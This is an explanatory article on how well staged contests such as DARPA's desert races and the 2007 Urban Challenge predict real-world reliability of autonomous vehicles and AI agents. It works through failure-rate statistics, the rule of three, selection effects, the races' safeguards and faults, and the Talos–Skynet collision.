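# How well staged demonstrations predict the real-world reliability of autonomous systems

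## What a demonstration can and cannot show

In a staged demonstration, an organiser or the system's maker sets the place, time, tasks and rules in advance. Much of what the public believes about autonomous machines comes from such demonstrations, including races, tournaments and launch videos. Field reliability is how often a system completes its work without failure in ordinary use, where nobody has arranged the conditions. A system can succeed in a demonstration many years before it is reliable in the field. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, but driverless taxis did not open to the public until about fifteen years later.

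### DARPA and its contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has developed technology for the US military since 1958, organised the desert race. DARPA (2014) describes the first race, in 2004, as its first major attempt to attract new people and ideas with a prize. The long-term aim was to develop vehicles that could replace soldiers in supply convoys and other dangerous work. DARPA has since held similar competitions for disaster robots, air combat and computer security.

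| Year | Contest | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Grand Challenge | Drive 142 miles of desert | No finisher; the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles |
| 2005 | Grand Challenge | Drive 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished |
| 2007 | Urban Challenge | Drive a staged city course among moving traffic | Six of 11 teams finished |
| 2015 | Robotics Challenge finals | Eight disaster-relief tasks in 60 minutes | KAIST of South Korea won among 23 teams |
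| 2016 | Cyber Grand Challenge | Find and patch software flaws without human help | Mayhem won among seven machines |
| 2020 | AlphaDogfight Trials | Simulated air combat | Software beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 |
| 2021 | Subterranean Challenge final | Map and search tunnels, caves and urban underground | Team CERBERUS won with physical robots |
| 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final | Find and repair flaws in critical software | Team Atlanta won |

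Some DARPA prize contests don't concern autonomy. *DARPA Prize Competitions* also lists one for launching satellites at short notice, which nobody won, and one for forecasting where ocean floats would drift.

### Four different predictions

One successful demonstration is strong evidence only that the task is possible. People tend to also take it as evidence of when the technology will be in use, how reliable it will be, and in what conditions it will work.

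A single success shows that a task is possible for a machine, as long as nobody secretly helped it. Walker, who directed the Cyber Grand Challenge, made a similar point in remarks published by Defense Media Network. He compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he noted "didn't go very far".

A demonstration does not show when a system will be ready for everyday use. That depends on cost, law and the slow removal of rare failures, and spectators see none of that work. *Grand Challenge*, a page in DARPA's own history of the agency, credits the races with helping to make fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty" for the first quarter of the century. But DARPA wrote that in hindsight, and it conceded in 2014 that the effects of the contests were not easy to quantify.

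Reliability is a frequency, so measuring it takes many runs. A demonstration course also includes only a small sample of the conditions a system is built for, and the organiser chooses that sample. These conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are particular places, weather, traffic, inputs and users.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose a vehicle fails on average α times per mile, where a failure is anything that ends the run. Cut a distance of x miles into N short pieces. The vehicle gets through any one piece with a probability close to 1 − αx/N. If α is the same on every piece, and if the outcome on one piece has no bearing on the next, then the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − αx/N) multiplied by itself N times. As the pieces shrink, that product approaches

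P(no failure in x miles) = e^(−αx)

The mean distance between failures is 1/α.

A car that averages 1,000 miles between failures would complete a 132-mile course without one about 88% of the time, and a car that averages 100,000 miles would do so about 99.9% of the time. Someone who watched one run of each would most likely see two clean finishes and no difference. In taxi fleets that each covered a million miles a day, the first design would fail about 1,000 times a day and the second about ten.

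The formula works for any unit of exposure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies it to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It replaces miles with the minutes a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks about a third as long, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. The measured difference between the 50% and 80% task lengths is larger than the formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed half the time.

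### When the failure rate is not constant

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, limit the constant-rate model to a finalised vehicle in unchanging surroundings. Real test programmes rarely meet those conditions, because developers change their software during testing and move vehicles to new cities. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites road data in which disengagements per mile (handovers from the software to a human driver) changed noticeably as the miles accumulated.

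A subtler problem arises when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. If half the tasks in a batch have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 1 per hour, the expected success rate on one-hour tasks is 64%. A single constant failure rate fitted to that figure predicts 1% success at ten hours, but the true figure is 18%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. Across the batch, failures therefore seem to become rarer the longer a task goes on, even though the rate within each task is constant.

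It remains open whether an AI agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the hypothesis that the rate is constant, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining rate for every model. Ord also called the task lengths at which agents are 99% reliable "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ by a factor of twenty. Zhao then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success curves of this kind cannot be used to distinguish a declining rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can help. Under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, Zhao's estimates from such runs are evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models in one data release, but in a later release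 the result depends on how the human completion times were obtained.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a controlled test, gives more support to the simple model in which every step has the same chance of failure. That model fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. The rest had a threshold or a cliff, where strong AI models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then broke down. Short demonstrations would miss this breakdown, because nearly every run below the critical length succeeds.

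### When failures arrive together

Failures are not independent when one event affects many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request advice or permission from a remote person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" of requests, creating a backlog that delayed some responses. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars freezing mid-ride. Some of them blocked other robotaxis, as a commentary from Stanford CIS noted, so freeing one car could require freeing another first.

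Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, ten or more cars will stall on the same day about once in nine million days. If all stalls instead come from a citywide event that stops every car on one day in 1,000, each car fails just as often, but the city gets 1,000 stalled cars at once. A developer who tests only on days without such an event will see no stalls, however many cars take part, and will learn nothing about the days when every car stops.

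Repeated trials of one machine are not fully independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, model the successive decisions of a car's safety monitor as independent, but call that assumption "only approximate, at best". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of runs in which one AI agent repeated one task. In 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Ten runs of one task, or ten rehearsals of one demonstration, therefore give much less information than single runs of ten tasks.

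### The rule of three

Grant both assumptions for the moment, and suppose a system has completed n miles, hours or operations without a failure. Which failure rates does that record count against? A system with rate α would produce a clean record with probability e^(−αn). Set this equal to 5% and solve:

αn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so α ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations.

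One clean run of 132 miles, then, is compatible at the 95% level with a failure every 44 miles.

The bound is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the actual rate may be far lower. Nor does the bound mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the system, which the data then revise, and Zhao and colleagues stress that the two notions of confidence have very different meanings. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate may backfire when someone feeds the number into a further calculation or decision.

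### Why rare harms need enormous distances

The rarer the failures, the more testing the rule requires. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. They used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

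Testing for more common harms is more practical. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same method requires 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which that fleet could drive in two months.

By the same formula, a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. It would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer than they are.

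These figures rest on assumptions that mostly favour the car. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They also used a nationwide average as the benchmark, because they were considering a vehicle that could drive wherever a person can. A taxi confined to a few city districts would need a different benchmark. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on the 2020 study with Zhao, identified a more basic assumption in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He said the argument works by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used".

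An objector in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, challenged the fleet size of 100 cars, correctly pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would consist of cars already in ordinary use, so the proof would come long after release, and the software would have to remain unchanged for 14 years to keep the miles comparable.

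A more promising approach is to also count other evidence, such as checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues show that strong prior grounds for confidence can substantially reduce the driving required, but they accept that some reliability targets will stay too high to verify in practice.

### The runs that nobody sees

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the observer sees every run. Usually the observer sees a selection.

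The most obvious selection is of teams. In 2005, by DARPA's count, 195 teams entered and five vehicles finished. If 100 teams each had a 3% chance of completing a course, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A vehicle that finished would still have a 97% chance of failing on a second run. Real teams differ in skill, so a real winner is better than the average entrant, but a single race cannot show how much of the result was due to skill. Adding up the finishers' distances does not correct for this selection. Their five runs total 660 miles without a failure, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than one per 220 miles, but this calculation leaves out every vehicle that broke down.

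A company that films its own robot can also choose which run to show. If the robot succeeds one time in five, ten takes give an 89% chance of at least one successful run. Public contests are better in this respect because the organiser fixes the date and failures happen in public. In DARPA's 2004 contest, the top-scoring vehicle stopped after 7.5 miles, and the run could not be redone to get a better result.

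The organiser also chooses the course. DARPA made the final round of its Robotics Challenge harder after teams did well in the 2013 trials. That is sensible for a research agency, which learns little from a contest that everyone wins or everyone loses, but it means that the share of finishers depends partly on how well the organiser guessed what the entrants could do. A failure rate calculated from the result applies only to that course on that day. For example, driving in the desert without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate there, but not on the rate in city traffic.

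## The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA held its first race on 13 March 2004, on a route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. It offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete the 142 miles in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started. Carnegie Mellon University's went the farthest, covering 7.4 miles according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) or 7.5 according to DARPA. DARPA's report to Congress (2006) quoted a magazine's account of one vehicle that crashed into a fence, another that went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some that never moved.

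Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, said that it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Online Extra*, 2004). He wanted to interest people in the problem. Urmson and colleagues call the race a technical success, because the leading vehicles kept up speeds that nobody had demonstrated before. But the result was badly misleading as a forecast, since five vehicles finished a desert course of similar length only nineteen months later. A failed demonstration can therefore be as poor a guide to timing as a successful one.

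### How DARPA staged the second race

DARPA selected the entrants for the 2005 race in stages. It judged 136 videos, then sent staff to watch 118 vehicles each drive a course of about 200 metres three times. It invited 43 teams to a speedway in California to drive a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Twenty-three of those teams went on to race in the desert.

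DARPA reported that scores at every stage correlated with results in the race. This correlation is evidence that a short staged test can predict results in a longer one, at least when the two are much alike and only days or months apart. But the prediction was far from perfect. A vehicle named Mojavaton completed the speedway course but managed only 23 miles of the desert race.

The race took place on 8 October 2005. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford University-led team, won the $2 million prize in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax built by Oshkosh, took nearly 13 hours of driving at an average of 10.2 miles per hour. Officials stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it and let it finish the next day. DARPA described TerraMax's time on the course, including the overnight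 stop, as the first recorded case of a ground vehicle operating autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from commands to stop and resume and refuelling with five gallons of diesel.

The 23 vehicles drove a total of 1,112 miles. More than half of them covered 26 miles or less, and 18 stopped short of the finish. If each of those stops counts as a failure, the field averaged one failure per 62 miles, a much poorer record than the finishers' 660 failure-free miles.

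### A course prepared for robots

The teams could not rehearse on the course, because DARPA had closed the area to them since July and gave them the exact route only two hours before the start. But the route file they then received settled many driving decisions in advance. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the Stanford team's own account, describes a file of 2,935 GPS points that marked out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with a speed limit for each stretch. A vehicle therefore never had to choose its route. On 68% of the course, the speed of the team's vehicle followed from calculations made in advance, using DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns.

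The only moving obstacles were the other robots, and officials kept them apart. The vehicles started at five-minute intervals. When a faster one caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it while it was stationary. They paused Stanley twice, for a total of 9 minutes and 20 seconds, to give more space to H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle just ahead. At mile 101.5 they paused H1ghlander, the only other robot Stanley encountered that day, and Stanley passed it.

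These pauses were interventions, even though the race rules banned all manual help. They delayed Stanley and didn't correct any driving error, but they removed the need to overtake a moving vehicle. They also required many people. A crew with a wireless stop switch followed each robot, 40 people staffed an operations centre, and DARPA used more than 200 staff in the final two weeks.

The vehicles had to do more than follow a line of GPS points. The course ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. The corridor matched the ground so poorly there that Stanley had to drive an average of 66 centimetres to the right of its centre. Thrun and colleagues suspected that driving 66 centimetres further to the left would have been "fatal in many places". The race therefore did test Stanley's ability to find the road with its own sensors.

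### What 418 clean miles could prove

The Stanford team tracked its progress by the mean distance between catastrophic failures, which were those that forced the human driver in the car during tests to intervene. This distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, which was still far too short for the race. At a constant rate of one failure per 20 miles, a car would finish a 132-mile course about once in 700 attempts.

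The team then removed bugs, froze the software and drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, that record does not exclude a failure rate as high as 3/418, or 0.0072 per mile, at the 95% level. A car with that rate would fail every 139 miles on average. Its chance of finishing the race would be

e^(−0.0072 × 132) ≈ 39%

Stanley may have been far better than this, but the team could not tell from the failure-free miles alone whether the car would almost always finish or would fail three times in five. To establish a 90% chance of finishing, the team would have needed about 3,800 miles without a failure, roughly three times the distance Stanley had driven autonomously in its whole development. Some of the 418 miles were also laps of the same test course, including a single run of 200 miles, so the testing covered less ground than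 the total suggests.

Winning the race added little to this evidence. Including the 132 race miles brings the record to 550 miles and improves the bound only to one failure per 183 miles. Even that bound is generous, since the record attracts attention partly because Stanley won.

### Faults in the winning run

Early in the race, the stream of data from Stanley's laser sensors began to stall for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds at a time. At its average speed, the car travelled about nine metres during the longest stall. The stalls caused the software to put the wrong times on the laser readings, so obstacles that did not exist appeared on its map. Thrun and colleagues counted 17 stalls, nearly all between miles 22 and 35.

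Stanley swerved significantly four times to avoid phantom obstacles. One swerve took it onto a berm, a raised bank of earth beside the track, and another happened on an open lake bed, where there was nothing to hit. The team concluded that the car was never in danger, because the berm was drivable, and that the main effect was lost time.

That is a fair description, but the outcome depended on where the stalls happened. According to DARPA, in many parts of the course a vehicle that left the centre of the route quickly got stuck in soft sand or met impassable ground. During one swerve, Stanley strayed 10.7 metres from the centre line. A much smaller error in Beer Bottle Pass could have destroyed the car. Stanley swerved four times in 132 miles, an average of once every 33 miles, and on worse ground any of those swerves might have ended the run. After mile 37.85, the problem recurred only once,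 at mile 120.66, and did not visibly affect the driving.

None of this was recorded as a failure in the race results. With nobody in the driver's seat to intervene, the car lost a few minutes and still won. In testing, a safety driver who saw the car veer towards a bank of earth could well have grabbed the wheel, and the team would then have recorded a catastrophic failure.

The team also adapted the car to the test. Stanley carried a radar system that was highly effective at detecting large obstacles, such as vehicles abandoned in the desert, but the software connecting the radar to its computer repeatedly caused trouble at the qualifying event. The team had also seen enough of DARPA's course design to judge that large obstacles were unlikely in fast sections, and that the camera would probably detect any that appeared. It therefore raced without the radar. This was a sensible way to win,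 but a vehicle for ordinary use would have needed a working radar or an adequate substitute.

Thrun and colleagues wrote that the most important limitation was the static environment, and that Stanley was "unable to navigate in traffic". Even in a static environment, the software could handle only some types of obstacle. For example, it could not tell tall grass from rocks, which matters for any vehicle driving off a track.

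### The goal of 2015

In 2003 DARPA chose autonomous ground vehicles as the subject of its prize to support a goal that Congress had set three years earlier. In *Public Law 106–398*, Congress directed the armed forces to aim for "the fielding of unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so that one-third of "operational ground combat vehicles" would be unmanned by 2015.

Later accounts often overstate the scope of the goal. Route Fifty described it as a third of all the Defense Department's ground vehicles, and an article carried by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as 30% of all Army vehicles. The act's definition covers only combat vehicles acquired through the Future Combat System, a large Army modernisation programme. The act also defines an advanced unmanned vehicle to include "an autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled system", so a vehicle steered by a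 soldier from a distance would have counted towards the goal. The race rules prohibited remote control.

The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009 for what the Congressional Research Service calls programmatic and cost-associated reasons, which left the goal with no fleet to apply to. On the broader reading of the goal, the Army missed it anyway. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said the target of a third had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

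Shyu added that unmanned ground vehicles had been useful for certain missions, such as neutralising roadside bombs. Those vehicles were teleoperated, not autonomous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots* put the number of military robots in Iraq and Afghanistan in the thousands, including those at sea and in the air, and described soldiers, sailors and airmen controlling them remotely. The robots scouted dangerous ground and disarmed bombs.

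The 2005 race took place almost exactly ten years before the deadline. DARPA told Congress that the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. The race did show that this was possible, and DARPA acknowledged that operating safely in all environments remained a challenge, especially near people and in cities. But it also called the route representative of military resupply missions. The race could not support that claim, because an army cannot count on an empty road or a carefully prepared corridor, or spare a crew to follow each truck with a stop switch.

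### Convoys and combat vehicles

Convoys looked like the most direct use for the technology. Before the races, in a budget document for 2003, the U.S. Army planned a demonstration called Robotic Follower to show an unmanned ground capability for the Future Combat System. In January 2006, three months after the 2005 race, Oshkosh used technology from TerraMax to demonstrate a driverless version of an Army cargo truck that could carry 16.5 tons of ammunition, fuel or other supplies. By 2014, according to DARPA's review of the contests, Oshkosh had also developed a TerraMax vehicle for the Marine Corps.

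Two decades after the cargo truck's demonstration, the Army was still preparing to buy this capability. *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (U.S. Army, 2026), a February briefing, lists autonomous ground resupply and convoys among the roles for the Army's autonomy office. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that in August the Army selected six companies to supply what it describes as "production-ready" prototypes of autonomous vehicles that would bring supplies to infantry and evacuate the wounded.

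The Robotic Combat Vehicle was a more ambitious programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) traces it from a 2019 plan for light, medium and heavy versions that would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Operators in other vehicles would control them, but the Army hoped better software might eventually let one operator handle several, or let the vehicles act more autonomously. In 2020 the Army ordered four light and four medium prototypes. It later postponed the medium version, then merged the versions into a single design, with the first unit due to receive vehicles in fiscal year 2028.

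The Army assessed software for off-road driving in June 2024, almost nineteen years after five vehicles crossed 132 miles of desert. One official reported some progress but said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy".

The difference in terrain helps reconcile the two facts. The 2005 course consisted largely of dirt roads, gravel utility roads and trails, inside a corridor that DARPA had marked out. A vehicle guarding the flank of a tank formation has to drive off such roads and trails, across unprepared ground, and tell grass from rock. Both tasks counted as "off-road" driving, but the race tested only a small part of what the combat vehicle needed to do.

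The Army stopped the programme in 2025, at least partly for reasons other than unreliable autonomy. It objected to choosing a single supplier and paying almost $3 million per vehicle, according to an Army explanation quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* also cites concerns about whether the vehicle would survive in battle. The Army had not abandoned the idea, and in August 2025 it asked industry for cheaper options, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. DARPA's contest did not assess price or survival under fire, and either can keep a technically capable machine out of service.

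### Who is driving in 2026

Progress has been clearest in machines that people steer. In November 2022 the Army received the first 16 of its Small Multipurpose Equipment Transports, eight-wheeled vehicles that carry some of the load for soldiers on foot. The manufacturer called them the first ground robots of their kind in the Army's history. A soldier drives one with a single-handed remote control, according to ASDNews' *GDLS Delivers S-MET* (2022). Defense Update reported that the contract was expected to supply 409 by 2025. The Army has since sought a second version that carries twice the load.

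In the summer of 2025, a single Ukrainian robot armed with a machine gun defended an important intersection for 45 days, a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The account comes from the unit that used the robot and concerns one success, so it has the same selection problem as a company's best video. Unlike the desert races, the mission faced an enemy trying to disrupt it. But a person controlled the robot from about 10 kilometres away, so the mission is weak evidence of how well a machine would do on its own.

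The Marine Corps' ROGUE-Fires may be closer to ordinary service than any other vehicle that steers itself. Oshkosh, the builder of TerraMax, is producing it with a self-driving system from the company Forterra, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. Production shows that a customer wants the vehicle, but not how often the Marines will let it drive itself or how far it will go between failures.

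The Army has been testing similar software on a modest scale. In August 2025 it awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI contracts together worth about $15.5 million to fit their systems to existing infantry vehicles. Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) describes how American troops used two of Overland AI's own vehicles to provide covering fire and clear obstacles during African Lion 2026, a large military exercise. An exercise involves real soldiers and rough conditions, but its organisers decide what the vehicles have to do.

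The US Army's institutions are now changing faster than its fleet of unmanned vehicles. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reported that an Army memo of 1 October 2026 ordered a new command for autonomous systems and a single office to buy the most important of them. The memo set no date for the command to start work. A month later, Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, noted that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones that Ukraine is buying. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, published the same week, described the United States as still working towards substantial fielding of larger unmanned vehicles, and singled out the small equipment carrier as a notable advance.

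The Army scheduled demonstrations of the three companies' infantry vehicles for May 2026. One purpose, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, was to assess "the reliability of commercial autonomy". More than twenty years after Stanley's win, the Army still had to find out how reliably such vehicles could drive themselves on its missions.

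## The Urban Challenge of 2007

Stanley could not drive in traffic, so DARPA added traffic to its third race. On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles and about fifty cars driven by people shared the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California. The driverless vehicles had six hours to reach a list of checkpoints while obeying California's traffic code, which meant taking turns at junctions, merging, parking and passing stopped vehicles. *DARPA Announces Semi Finalists in Robot Challenge* described safe operation in traffic as essential to the US military's plans for such vehicles.

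### The course and its safeguards

The course ran mostly through the base's abandoned housing area, with some added dirt roads. DARPA gave every team a digital road map 24 hours before the start. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller et al., 2008) reports that the map gave the GPS positions of roads, lanes, junctions and parking spaces. On the day, each team received its checkpoints, split into three missions. Between missions, the vehicles returned to the start, where their crews cleaned the sensors and loaded the next mission file.

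Teams could also preview the course. The leaders of the winning teams said they had programmed extra GPS points along it, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). John Leonard, who led the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had not realised that DARPA would allow this. His team had expected little GPS coverage and built its car, Talos, to find its way mainly with lasers, radar and cameras. Talos looked more hesitant than the winning cars and finished fourth. Spectators could not tell how much of the winning cars' smoothness came from better driving software and how much from the extra GPS points.

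Which approach was closer to ordinary use is debatable. A team led by Ford thought the supplied map was unrealistically sparse. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) assumed in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* that both civilian and military vehicles would eventually have detailed maps.

A DARPA chase car followed every robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio or shut off its engine. Race control could also halt every vehicle on the course at once. It did so when TerraMax, the large truck that had finished the 2005 race, sat motionless for about twenty minutes during a parking task, then accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for a building. *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report by Oren, describes several more of these stops during the first mission.

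The stop switches also kept the number of collisions down. Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions and five close calls between robots. Officials paused vehicles in three of the close calls, one of which they had helped to cause by pausing a robot in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. They expected the University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben, to continue past it on the left, but Ben had already begun to move right. They paused Ben in time, and it went on to finish the race.

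Urmson and colleagues, from the winning team, noted that the event had no pedestrians, traffic lights, bumper-to-bumper traffic or "adversarial drivers". Nobody sat in the robots, so the race did not test how a car and a driver would share control. The weather was fine and the top speed was 30 miles per hour. The human drivers also adapted to the robots. They could not make eye contact, so they watched the robots' front wheels to predict what the robots would do next.

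### Six finishers, three of them with help

Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe entered by a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize, averaging about 14 miles per hour. Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. The cars from Cornell University, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania also finished, but Urmson and colleagues report that each needed some human intervention. In its short account of the race, DARPA counts six finishers and does not mention the interventions.

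Sources also differ on how far the vehicles drove. Fletcher and colleagues give 60 miles, and the 2009 article by Urmson and colleagues gives 60 in one place and 52 in another. The difference may be because the final was shorter than announced. In the winning team's longer paper, published in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) give an announced distance of 97 kilometres (60 miles) and an actual distance of 85 kilometres (about 53 miles). The distance also varied by team, because DARPA specified checkpoints and let the vehicles choose their routes. Oren puts the average at 55 miles.

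Even the three unaided finishers made mistakes. Boss made two needless U-turns, which added two miles to its route. Junior repeatedly looped through one section of the course because of a minor bug, and a GPS error caused Odin to drive partly off the road for short periods.

Electronic Design quoted William Whittaker, the leader of the winning team, as saying that robots sometimes "change the belief of what is possible". The race justifies that claim, because three cars drove more than 50 miles among moving vehicles with nobody at the wheel.

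### Seventeen recoveries in the winning run

Boss had a separate system for recovering when it got stuck. When the car failed to reach the next point on its planned path, the software raised a counter and tried a slightly riskier maneuver. On an ordinary road, it first aimed for points farther along the lane. If that failed, it backed up to get a new view and tried again. Eventually, it made a U-turn to look for another route. If the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, another program chose a random movement nearby to try to dislodge the car or clear a false sensor reading.

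Boss used this system 17 times in the final, or about once every three miles. In 14 cases the first step was enough, and Urmson and colleagues say an outside observer would generally not have noticed anything wrong. The other three took more than half of the 11 minutes the car spent recovering. They included the needless U-turns, which Boss made because its software had registered a lane as completely blocked by traffic when there was no traffic.

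A recovery system is good engineering, because software this complex will always contain faults. But it means that a clean run may depend on the backup as well as the main software. Boss finished partly because its backup worked all 17 times, a record that is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about one in six. A spectator who saw only the two wrong turns would have had no reason to question the backup's reliability.

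Cornell's car, Skynet, had a similar system, which activated ten times during the race. One of those activations contributed to a collision with Talos.

### How Talos and Skynet collided

Engineers from both teams reconstructed the accident from the two cars' logs. It happened about four and a half hours into the race, at a junction where both cars had to turn onto a one-way loop.

1. Skynet arrived first and began its turn. Its software had joined the map's GPS points with straight lines, which at a sharp bend cut off much of the real lane. Concrete barriers occupied much of the rest. Small variations in the laser readings were enough to make the remaining gap appear too narrow, and the car braked repeatedly.
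2. A phantom obstacle then appeared on Skynet's internal map. It lasted only about two seconds, but the software declared the lane blocked and started the recovery routine. Skynet reversed towards the stop line.
3. Talos had stopped behind Skynet's chase car. A bug in Talos's map made the lane three metres wider on the left than it should have been. Instead of queuing, Talos drove past the chase car to the stop line.
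4. Talos detected no traffic approaching from the left and entered the junction. Its software had classed Skynet as a cluster of static objects, and it planned a path that went around Skynet on the left and then cut back in front of it.
5. As Talos pulled out to pass, another small change in the readings made Skynet's own path appear clear. Skynet moved forward at 1.5 metres per second. Its software disregarded Talos, which was outside the lane that Skynet had computed, and began to track it as a moving object only one second before impact.
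6. Talos's software treated an object as moving only if its measured speed exceeded 3 metres per second. Skynet was travelling at half that speed, so Talos made no prediction of where it would go. Talos ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before contact. DARPA's pause command came 0.4 seconds before contact, too late to prevent it.

The cars suffered only scrapes, and both finished the race. Talos would have passed Skynet safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had moved faster than 3 metres per second.

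Observers on the day knew much less about what had happened. A member of Cornell's team told Oren that a bug in a throttle controller had stalled Skynet, but the later study of the logs does not include this explanation. Oren also mistook this collision for the first contact between robots in the race. Talos had collided with Caroline, Team CarOLO's car, about an hour and a half earlier, for much the same reason. Caroline was creeping forward, and Talos tried to steer around it as if it were a static object.

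Two collisions with a common cause in one afternoon point to a systematic weakness rather than bad luck. DARPA's qualifying rounds had used human drivers as traffic, so the teams had little chance to learn how their cars would respond to another robot that hesitated, reversed and crept forward.

### Why the causes were more than bugs

Fletcher and colleagues treat the widened lane as a simple bug that better testing could have caught. They call the other causes "more than just bugs" because those causes arose from design decisions that were difficult to get right.

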